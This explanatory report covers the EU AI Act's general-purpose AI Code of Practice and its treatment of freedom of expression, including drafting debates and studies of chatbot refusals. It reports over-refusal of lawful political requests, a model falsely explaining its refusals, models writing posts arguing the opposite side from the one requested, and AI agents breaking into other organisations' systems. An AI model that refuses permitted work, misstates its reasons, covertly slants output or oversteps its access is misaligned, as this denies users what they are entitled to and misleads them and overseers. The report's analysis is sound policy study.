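# Risks to freedom of expression and media pluralism from general-purpose AI

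## What does the EU Code of Practice require on freedom of expression?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The European Union regulates them under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Every company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, called a provider, has duties on documentation and copyright. Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to test them, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (quoted from activeMind.legal's *Article 55*), and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

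The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. The phrase "freedom of expression and information" occurs once in its safety chapter, in a list of examples in an appendix. A provider that signs the chapter therefore has to consider the subject. It may have to do more, depending on the procedure around that list and, in particular, on how it interprets the legal definition of a systemic risk.

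The right to freedom of expression comes from Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas "without interference by public authority". Under the same article, the "freedom and pluralism of the media shall be respected". Media pluralism means that many independent news sources and viewpoints exist and that the public can reach them. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. On its face it does not bind a private company deciding what its chatbot will discuss, so a provider's duties to its users in this area come mostly from legislation like the AI Act.

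### Who has signed, and what signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes it as an adequate tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. Providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties and prove by other means that they do. Signatories get a lighter burden and more predictable supervision because the Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow the Code.

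Adhering to the Code does not give providers immunity under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes compliance with the Code as providing a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the Code's own wording is weaker, stating that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The requirements discussed below leave most signatories largely unaffected, because the safety chapter matters only for the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers worldwide.

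### The wording of Appendix 1

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial online copy of the final text, kept by one of its drafters. Appendix 1.1 opens with five types of risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A single sentence of examples follows, covering major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, "freedom of expression and information", non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

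Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they list what could go wrong. The Code uses this wording for commitments, so a signatory can't ignore the examples it finds inconvenient, but drawing on an example is a light duty. Reducing one of the listed risks can also increase another. The obvious way to reduce hateful or false content is to make a model refuse more requests, but this can also restrict lawful expression. The appendix doesn't rank these risks or explain how to trade one off against another.

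The appendix does not use the words "media pluralism", although the Charter article behind the example devotes a sentence to the subject. By contrast, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on very large platforms and search engines, covers freedom of expression "including media pluralism", according to PPC Land's summary. A provider concerned about how AI answers affect the supply of news could still assess this risk under freedom of information or democratic processes, but it would have to identify the risk on its own.

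### From the list to an assessment

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to interests such as public health, security or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the products that run on it.

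The Code turns this definition into a procedure, which a signatory has to complete before it places a model on the market:

1. **List the candidates (Measure 2.1).** The signatory compiles risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It starts from the five types and takes into account research, incident data, experience with similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office has communicated.
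2. **Test the candidates (Appendices 1.2 and 1.3).** It checks each one against three "essential characteristics", which repeat the Act's definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the EU market, and spread at scale. It also looks at where the risk comes from. The possible sources include what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and circumstances such as how many people use it.
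3. **Add the specified systemic risks (Appendix 1.4).** There are four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Every signatory to the chapter must assess these.
4. **Analyse (Measures 2.2 to 3.5).** For each risk still on the list, the signatory writes scenarios, evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keeps monitoring after release.
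5. **Decide (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).** It sets criteria for an acceptable level of risk and goes ahead only if the model meets them.
6. **Mitigate (Measure 5.1).** If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

The Code requires providers to consider risks to freedom of expression when they identify possible systemic risks, but does not guarantee that these risks will be treated as systemic. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Code's specified risks a "mandatory floor", and freedom of expression is not among them. The closest specified risk is harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model that systematically slanted its political answers to steer a large population might fall under this definition, but a model that merely declines to answer does not obviously do so.

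### A model that won't criticise a head of state

Suppose a model refuses to write lawful criticism of a head of state, such as a satirical column about a sitting president's record. The news apps and writing tools that run on the model then refuse too.

The provider could easily list this refusal as a candidate risk because it threatens fundamental rights, and freedom of expression is one of the examples given. The refusal can clearly spread at scale, since products that use the model tend to inherit it. Whether the impact is significant is more debatable, but the Act's definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, and a model with hundreds of millions of users has the necessary reach.

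The risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The model refuses because somebody chose certain training examples, wrote a certain system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) or installed a filter, and anybody could do the same to a much weaker model. Since the characteristics of a systemic risk are "essential", the provider could record that the risk is not systemic because it lacks one of them, and stop there without writing a scenario, running a test or setting a threshold.

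That conclusion is an inference from the text, not a ruling by the AI Office or a court, but it is a natural reading. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs lean towards a similar view of the systemic-risk duties in general. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they urged the Commission to interpret those duties "as only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities".

Appendix 1.3 gives some support to the opposite view, that something other than raw capability can make a risk systemic. Its sources of systemic risk include tendencies as well as capabilities, and two of the tendencies are "discriminatory bias" and misalignment with human values, such as "disregard for fundamental rights". Listing these would be odd if only raw capability counted. The counterargument is that a source helps explain where a risk comes from but does not replace the test for whether the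 risk is systemic. This seems somewhat stronger, because the essential characteristics of systemic risk come straight from the Act, which a voluntary code cannot widen.

A provider that wanted to keep the risk on its list would do better to argue that the refusal depends on capability. A crude keyword filter misses irony, allusion and paraphrase, and it works badly in smaller languages. A frontier model can recognise criticism in these forms, and people use it for more of their reading and writing because it is good. On this view, only advanced models can refuse thoroughly and selectively, and such refusal could fall under the "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" that Appendix 1.3.1 mentions among dangerous capabilities. The argument is reasonable, but the Code doesn't require a provider to make it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act institutionalises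 uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it. In this example, the uncertainty lets the provider leave the risk off its list, at least until the AI Office objects.

If the provider did keep the risk, it could carry out the later steps. It could send the model matched requests about different leaders in several languages, compare the refusal rates, and set a limit on the difference. Signatories normally define acceptable risk through tiers of model capability, which would make little sense here because a more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse more. But for risks outside the four specified ones, Measure 4.1 permits other criteria where tiers aren't suitable.

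### Refusals as a safety measure

Elsewhere, the chapter mostly treats refusals as a way to reduce risk. Measure 5.1 lists "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses" as an example of a safety mitigation, along with filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Neither is mandatory, but signatories must choose mitigations that are "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider could argue that a blanket refusal goes further than necessary. But under the glossary's definition, necessity depends on the risk the provider wants to reduce, with no mention of the effect on people who had a lawful reason to ask.

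The chapter requires signatories to make sure their safeguards hold up against people who try to break them, and to test this, but it doesn't require them to count over-refusals, which are lawful and not seriously harmful requests that the same safeguards block. The closest provision is a recital on innovation, in which signatories recognise the value of methods that reduce risk while keeping useful capabilities. The recital gives the example of biosecurity measures that don't unduly reduce a model's use in biomedicine, but no example involving journalism or political argument.

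Appendix 3.4, on resources for the teams that test models, also mentions refusals. Signatories must give these teams enough engineering support to find and fix any problem, such as a software bug or a refusal, that could lead them to underestimate a model's abilities. This is sensible, since a model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may look less dangerous than it is. But the appendix treats refusals only as measurement errors for testers to get past, and doesn't require anyone to consider whether the model should refuse ordinary users.

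### What the AI Office gets to see

The chapter's most useful provision for free expression may be its requirement that signatories prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before releasing a model. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include the system prompt and a list of the topics on which the provider intends the model to refuse. Under Measure 7.3, it must also describe how the provider identified risks of the five types. A deliberate refusal to criticise a head of state therefore belongs in the report, even if the provider has decided that the risk is not systemic, but a refusal that arose by accident in training won't appear there. The public may not see the list or the provider's reasoning, because signatories publish summaries of these reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

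Signatories must also report serious incidents. If a model's involvement has led to an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, they must report it within 15 days of learning of that involvement. (The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.) The 15-day deadline applies only if someone has broken such an obligation. A private company whose model declines to write satire probably hasn't, but a public authority that used the same model to answer citizens while carrying out EU law might have.

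Each signatory also has to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template repeats "freedom of expression and information" in a short list of example risks, then sketches concrete danger thresholds and safeguards for cyber offence, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. According to a bracketed note, developers should include every risk they have selected, "not just the four key risks". A developer could still copy the template, keep the phrase about freedom of expression, and select only those four risks. The template also includes a promise to explain in each model's documentation which risks the developer considered and why it excluded any. A signatory that kept this promise would at least have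 to put its argument about heads of state in writing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

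The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, with one set on the safety of advanced models and another on copyright and transparency. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In a speech reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring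 of how models are used.

She did not mention freedom of expression. Little can be inferred from this, because agents that hack companies are an obvious place for a small, new enforcer to start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chapter's chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI safety unit.

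The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build AI systems on another company's model complain that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. A publisher whose writing assistant won't discuss a president could use this channel to raise freedom of expression, but it would have to show that the provider had failed to assess a systemic risk. The provider would presumably answer first that a weaker model could have refused just as well.

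## How did the drafts treat free speech, and what did critics say?

A provider can set aside a speech risk that is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, but that test had not been settled when drafting began. The Commission published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025, and freedom of expression had a different place in each. During the drafting, digital-rights groups complained that providers could ignore risks to fundamental rights, while free-speech advocates feared that vague duties would push providers to suppress lawful speech.

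### From the first draft to the final text

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. Freedom of expression was not among them, but the draft covered the media indirectly. Under persuasion and manipulation, it gave "loss of trust in the media" and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge" as examples of harm. Every signatory would have had to assess that category, which is more than the final text requires on the subject. But the wording tied these harms to large-scale persuasion and disinformation, and AI answers could make knowledge more uniform even when nobody is trying to persuade people. The drafters also asked stakeholders which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

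The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, replaced both media examples with a broader phrase, "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour". Its list of risks mentioned freedom of expression once, in a note that the category of large-scale illegal discrimination "does not encompass the lawful exercise of freedom of expression and information". Here the right limited the provider's duty, so that a provider worried about discrimination would have no reason to suppress lawful opinions. Neither of the later risk lists has an equivalent note. The second draft also introduced the capability test, as one of several considerations that signatories were "encouraged" to use.

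The drafts first treated harm to freedom of expression as a risk in its own right in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the compulsory risks to four, moved discrimination out of that group, and put the rest in Appendix 1.2, a list of other types of risk "for potential consideration". The second entry begins "Risks to fundamental rights, e.g.: risk to freedom of expression". Signatories had to select such a risk for assessment only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model.

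Critics called this list optional, which is not quite accurate. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) cites a passage in which the drafters use that word, but the passage is about risk tiers (the graded levels of danger that a provider defines for each risk). A signatory would have had to assess any speech risk that it foresaw and found to pass the capability test. However, the drafters also described the Code as leaving room for additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which makes the critics' reading understandable.

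The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dropped the words "potential consideration". Signatories now "will draw upon" the examples, and the example of freedom of expression became "freedom of expression and information". The drafters also added some relevant sources of risk, such as a model's tendency "to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". But they kept the capability test and labelled it an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk.

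### Did the drafters read the Act too narrowly?

A week after the third draft came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, accused the drafters of departing from the AI Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. CDT objects that the draft requires a model to be advanced enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules, and then also requires each risk to be specific to those advanced capabilities. It considers the second requirement unnecessary, because a very widely used model amplifies ordinary risks through its reach alone. CDT adds that the Act lets the Commission set its own rules where technical standards neglect fundamental rights, and finds it "perplexing" that a code with the same fault would be acceptable.

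Later that month, the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Avaaz and others sent a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president. The letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), warns that providers would move from investigating risks to picking them, and that outside evaluators would then check only those risks. The signatories could cite support from lawmakers who had negotiated the Act and had just written to Virkkunen to reject the view that systemic risks must arise from high-impact capabilities.

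Neither the CDT paper nor the joint letter mentions freedom of expression by name. Their examples are mostly discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material, and the evidence for those does not necessarily apply to speech. CDT cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better. This is a good example of a rights risk that grows with capability, but CDT cites no comparable finding about refusals or slanted political answers. The letter comes closest to the subject when it quotes the International AI Safety Report on model outputs that are biased against "certain opinions".

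The drafters' reading of the law is the more natural one. The definition opens with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and then mentions reach and fundamental rights as ways in which a risk can have a significant impact. If reach were enough, the opening words would have no effect. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs call the capability requirement "the core component" of the definition. A letter from the Act's negotiators is evidence of what they meant, but it can't change the text that Parliament and the member states adopted.

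The critics do have one good argument from the Act's text. Article 51 lets the Commission apply the systemic-risk rules to a model whose *impact* is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are not. If every systemic risk must be specific to frontier capabilities, as the drafters read the Act, such a model might have no systemic risks to assess beyond the four compulsory ones. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one of whom worked on the Act as a parliamentary staffer, give the example of DeepSeek's R1. By its developer's figures, R1 fell below the Act's threshold for training compute, but the AI Office could have designated it because of its number of users. They argue that DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without addressing the model's reported problems with bias and harmful content. This oddity in the drafters' reading is probably a small one, since it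 only affects models that the Commission designates for their impact.

### Do other laws cover the gap?

The drafters also gave a practical justification. In a note to the European Commission's third draft, they described some of the risks they had dropped from the compulsory list as serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates dominant "gatekeeper" companies.

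CDT went through these laws one by one:

- **The AI Act's rules on AI systems** apply to finished products, and many products built on a general-purpose model fall into none of the regulated categories. Even for high-risk systems, the developer only has to manage risks that it can reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information.
- **The GDPR** covers personal data, and regulators are still working out how it applies to models.
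- **The DSA** does require an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model provider would have to run such a service as well.
- **The DMA** contains no duties specific to fundamental rights, and not every model provider is a gatekeeper.

CDT is largely right about this, and its case is arguably stronger for speech than for privacy, where the GDPR at least applies in principle. A small company might build a writing assistant on the model from the previous section, which refuses to write satire about a head of state. The company is not a very large platform, its product is unlikely to count as high-risk, and it can't retrain the model. None of the four laws would obviously require anyone to assess the refusal. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a related point in its response to the third draft,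 comparing general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle built around them.

The DSA has a further weakness even where it applies. An initial analysis of the first risk reports under that law, cited by CDT, found that platforms had concentrated on what their users post and neglected risks from the design of their own services, a category that includes a model's refusals.

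The final text partly met the critics' demands. It put freedom of expression on a list that signatories must consider. The critics also wanted providers to assess rights risks in full, with thresholds and outside evaluators, but providers still have to do this only if the risk passes the capability test. The final text also did not return discrimination to the compulsory risks.

### The argument that the duties themselves chill speech

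Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, had raised the opposite concern shortly before the first draft appeared, about the duty in the Act that the Code would spell out. In *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era* (2024), he notes that the Act refers to negative effects on "society as a whole". He thinks providers will struggle to tell whether a text that promotes a protest, criticises the government or opposes abortion could therefore count as a systemic risk.

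The incentive he describes is roughly that a provider may face a fine and bad publicity for doing too little about a risk, but no comparable penalty for refusing too much lawful speech. Most of the people it refuses will never complain to a regulator. Refusing is therefore the safer choice when a provider is unsure about a type of request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €300 million, so avoiding even a 1% chance of that fine is worth €3 million. Few controversial topics bring in that much revenue. Providers will tend to refuse speech that officials or the public dislike, since that is what attracts attention to them.

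Calvet-Bademunt expects the Code to strengthen the effect, because a provider would have little reason to depart from it to protect unpopular speech. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines, according to the legal analysis *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. This gives signatories another reason to follow the Code closely.

The incentive exists but is probably weaker for chatbots than for social media. A platform that deletes one post still has millions of others to show, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request has nothing else to offer the user, who may be paying and can try a competitor within seconds.

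### What the DSA precedent shows

As evidence, Calvet-Bademunt cites the DSA and the conduct of Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of it until September 2024. In the summer of 2023, Breton said platforms could face shutdowns if they didn't crack down on problematic content during riots. He softened the statement after 66 civil-society organisations protested. That October, after the Israel-Hamas war began, he sent letters to Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube that, in Calvet-Bademunt's view, wrongly equated disinformation with illegal content. In August 2024, he wrote to X shortly before Elon Musk's live conversation with a US presidential candidate, warning that the Commission was monitoring content that might incite violence, hate and racism, including "debates and interviews in the context of elections".

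These episodes are good evidence that a politician can use a vague duty to pressure companies. They are weaker evidence that the pressure works, since Calvet-Bademunt doesn't identify any lawful posts that platforms removed because of the letters.

Some defenders of the DSA accept part of the criticism. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Clear-Eyed Look at the EU’s Digital Rules* describes a letter in which European legal scholars and others insist that regulators must enforce the systemic-risk rules in a content-agnostic way, meaning they can't use the rules to target particular lawful content. They acknowledge that officials could abuse the rules to suppress lawful speech, but argue that this would violate EU law. That is a reasonable legal answer, but it may not reassure a company that has received a threatening letter and would have to go to court to prove its point.

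How far the precedent applies to AI models depends on how similar the DSA and the AI Act are. *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation* treats both as parts of a single European approach that combines procedural safeguards, risk regulation and co-regulation with industry. Both laws require companies to look for and reduce risks to society in their own products, and the Commission enforces both duties. However, the DSA expressly protects freedom of expression in its list of systemic risks, whereas the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers only to fundamental rights in general. The DSA also deals with published posts, and people can usually see when their posts have been removed and object. A model's refusal comes before any text exists, so it restricts speech less directly but is harder to notice.

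The most important difference is that the AI Act has a capability test and the DSA doesn't. Calvet-Bademunt quotes the Act's definition without its opening words, "specific to the high-impact capabilities". With those words included, most of his examples look much less worrying. A small, old model can write a protest leaflet, so the leaflet is hardly a risk specific to frontier capabilities, and the Act gives the provider no duty to prevent it. The test, which CDT wanted to remove, is therefore one of the better protections against the overreach that Calvet-Bademunt fears. If the drafters had made all of Appendix 1.2 compulsory, providers would have had to assess the risk to freedom of expression, but also the risk from "hateful, radicalising, or false content", much of which is lawful.

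### Where the Code could still restrict speech

Of the four compulsory risks, only harmful manipulation has much to do with political debate. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control. The third draft's definition of harmful manipulation covered distortions of people's behaviour that were likely to cause "significant harm on a large scale". At the last stage, Samwald and colleagues broadened the definition by dropping this threshold and covering beliefs as well as behaviour.

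Election campaigns use two of the methods in the definition, persuasion and personalised targeting, to change the beliefs of large populations. The word "distortion" should exclude honest campaigning, and under a recital, signatories are to interpret the appendix in light of the probability and severity of harm. But a cautious provider may find it simpler to refuse all requests for targeted political messages than to decide which ones involve distortion. The second draft's note about the lawful exercise of free expression would have been useful here.

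De Cock (2025), in *From Upload to Output Filters?*, criticised a copyright measure in the second draft that would have made providers responsible for outputs too close to their training data. She compared it to the "upload filters" of an earlier EU copyright dispute, in which critics feared that platforms would have to block posts automatically.

### Has the AI Act changed what models say?

The evidence so far does not point to a chilling effect. *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025) found that chatbots refused controversial requests less often than in early 2024, although the EU had adopted the Act and finished the Code in the meantime. It attributes much of the variation between models to the companies' own design choices. If providers had been restricting speech because they anticipated the new duties, refusals should have risen. The finding is not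 conclusive, because the Commission gained its power to fine providers only in August 2026, ten months after the report came out. Companies may also have had commercial or political reasons to loosen their models that outweighed any effect of the Act.

The same report ranks the EU second of six jurisdictions for protecting free expression in AI, with 91.3% against 93.8% for the United States. Its summary still lists "poorly defined 'systemic risk' provisions" as a concern, three months after the final Code was supposed to clarify them. Researchers from the group repeated the warning in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*, after a Dutch regulator criticised chatbots and passed its findings to the Commission. They argue that the EU could lose its high position if it doesn't address these concerns.

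### Objections from the United States

American officials have made a harsher version of the argument, mostly about the DSA. CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?* quotes Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission calling that law "incompatible with America's free speech tradition". In 2026 testimony to Congress, Price quoted the new US National Security Strategy, which accuses the EU of "censorship of free speech and suppression of political opposition".

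According to the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), Commission officials told platforms that the supposedly voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation were meant to "fill [the] regulatory gap" until binding legislation arrived. There is some basis for comparing the AI Code with these earlier codes. In its first two drafts, the chairs listed the Code of Practice on Disinformation among the texts that had informed their work, but they removed the reference from the opening statement of the third. However, the AI Act was already in force when drafting began, so the Commission did not need the Code as a substitute for legislation. Article 55 of the Act binds even Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

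## Do AI companies' rules and refusals restrict lawful speech?

AI companies' rules and refusals do restrict lawful speech, though less than in early 2024, and the extent varies greatly by company. In tests from late 2025, the most permissive chatbot wrote everything researchers asked for, while others refused a quarter or more of lawful requests on controversial subjects. A 2026 study found that, on average, models refused requests to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as requests to criticise free ones.

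### Where restriction enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It can't easily reproduce views that are missing from the collection, and it tends to repeat what appears often in it. In some languages, governments produced much of this text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

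Developers can filter this training data, which excludes some speech but may offset restrictions on other speech. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian-language text for state propaganda. The paper argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian web disproportionately reflects the state's position. The text that remains after filtering may well be more balanced.

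The next stage is human feedback, in which people score the model's answers and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point out that providers rarely disclose how they instruct these raters. Outsiders therefore can't tell which opinions the raters treat as harmful.

Developers also fine-tune models on examples of requests to refuse. Over-refusal is a natural side effect, because the model may generalise from superficial features of the examples. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* reports inconsistent refusals by older models asked to answer as particular people. GPT-4 refused 23% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist revolutionary, and 98% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician. Its stated reason, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applied equally to both. Gemma, a smaller model, refused 29% of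 the time as a "black person" and 3% of the time as an "african-american person", a difference that is unlikely to be deliberate.

Separate filters can block a request or an answer, and usage policies set out what people may ask for. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared eight companies' policies with international human rights standards, which require restrictions on speech to be clear and necessary. All except xAI had rules on hate speech, but only Mistral AI listed precisely which groups its rules protect. DeepSeek prohibited content that is "offensive" or "vulgar", which could cover a great deal of political satire.

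### Answers that argue the other side

A model can also accept a request but write the opposite of what the user wanted. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University measured this in a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They turned 50 headlines from 30 news outlets into 264 opinion questions. They then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no" to each question, first in a direct answer and then in a social media post.

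Greene and Shapiro found that the models refused none of their requests. But when asked for posts arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote posts arguing "yes" 22% of the time, compared with 6% for Grok 4 and 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, DeepSeek was asked for a post against funding public broadcasting and wrote one calling it "a lifeline for education and culture".

Some of the 22% is probably error. The automated classifier that judged each post's stance was 89% accurate when checked against human coders, and a few questions had one side that was strange to argue, such as whether event organisers should prioritise safety. However, GPT-4o and DeepSeek took the requested side at least 91% of the time when they answered the same questions directly, so they could produce the arguments but seem to have avoided turning them into posts.

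Greene and Shapiro worry that users may not notice the redirection. Someone who asked for a post attacking public broadcasting will presumably notice that it praises public broadcasting instead, but a company that generates posts in bulk might not.

### How often do chatbots refuse?

The Future of Free Speech, the think tank where Calvet-Bademunt works, has run the longest series of tests. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave six chatbots the same 28 lawful prompts in January 2024, on subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. Some prompts asked for the main arguments behind a controversial view, and others for a Facebook post supporting or opposing it. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and were often willing to argue one side of a question but not the other.

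A repeat in 2025 found a refusal rate of about 25%, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article that Mchangama wrote for the American free-speech organisation. (It puts the number of prompts in 2024 at 268, but six chatbots with 28 prompts each makes 168.)

For the larger report of October 2025, the team gave eight models 64 prompts each. The table shows the share of prompts each model answered and its score in the team's ranking of "free-speech culture".

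| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All prompts | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | 57.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | 31.5% |
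| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | 21.9% |

The American and French models answered every request for arguments. All their refusals were of requests for Facebook posts, so they restricted people who wanted help with advocacy much more than people who wanted to understand a position. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, always on topics sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs.

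OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models in these tests, so the exact percentages are out of date. They were also imprecise at the time. The team submitted each prompt once, in English, and the gap between Claude and GPT-5 was only four prompts. The comparison with 2024 is also inexact because the team changed the set of prompts. But Anthropic's models went from answering 36% of prompts to 73%, and Google's from 46% to 91%. Changes that large are unlikely to come only from the choice of prompts.

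The ranking deserves less weight than the prompt test. Companies can score up to 66 points across 27 questions. The team wrote and answered the questions itself, although it invited the companies to comment. The prompt test and the terms of service are worth only 16 points each, and the rest are for other criteria, including published commitments to free speech, openness, and support for AI literacy and other languages. Mistral answered 95% of the prompts but came sixth, partly because it got no points for commitments. Second and fifth place are 1.6 points apart, so slightly different weights would reorder the middle of the ranking.

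### Criticism of repressive governments

Most of these prompts concerned controversies that people in democracies argue about freely. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examines in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) whether models also reproduce the speech restrictions of authoritarian states. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, sending all requests in English from an Australian internet address.

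*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) compares AI models' refusals across five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each jurisdiction, it asked every model to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as the head of state and the government, and repeated each request five times. The models refused 14% of requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. The refusal rate for China was 45%.

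Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the false claim that it couldn't produce such material about any political leader. The Board warns that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable.

The averages conceal large differences between models:

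- Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests.
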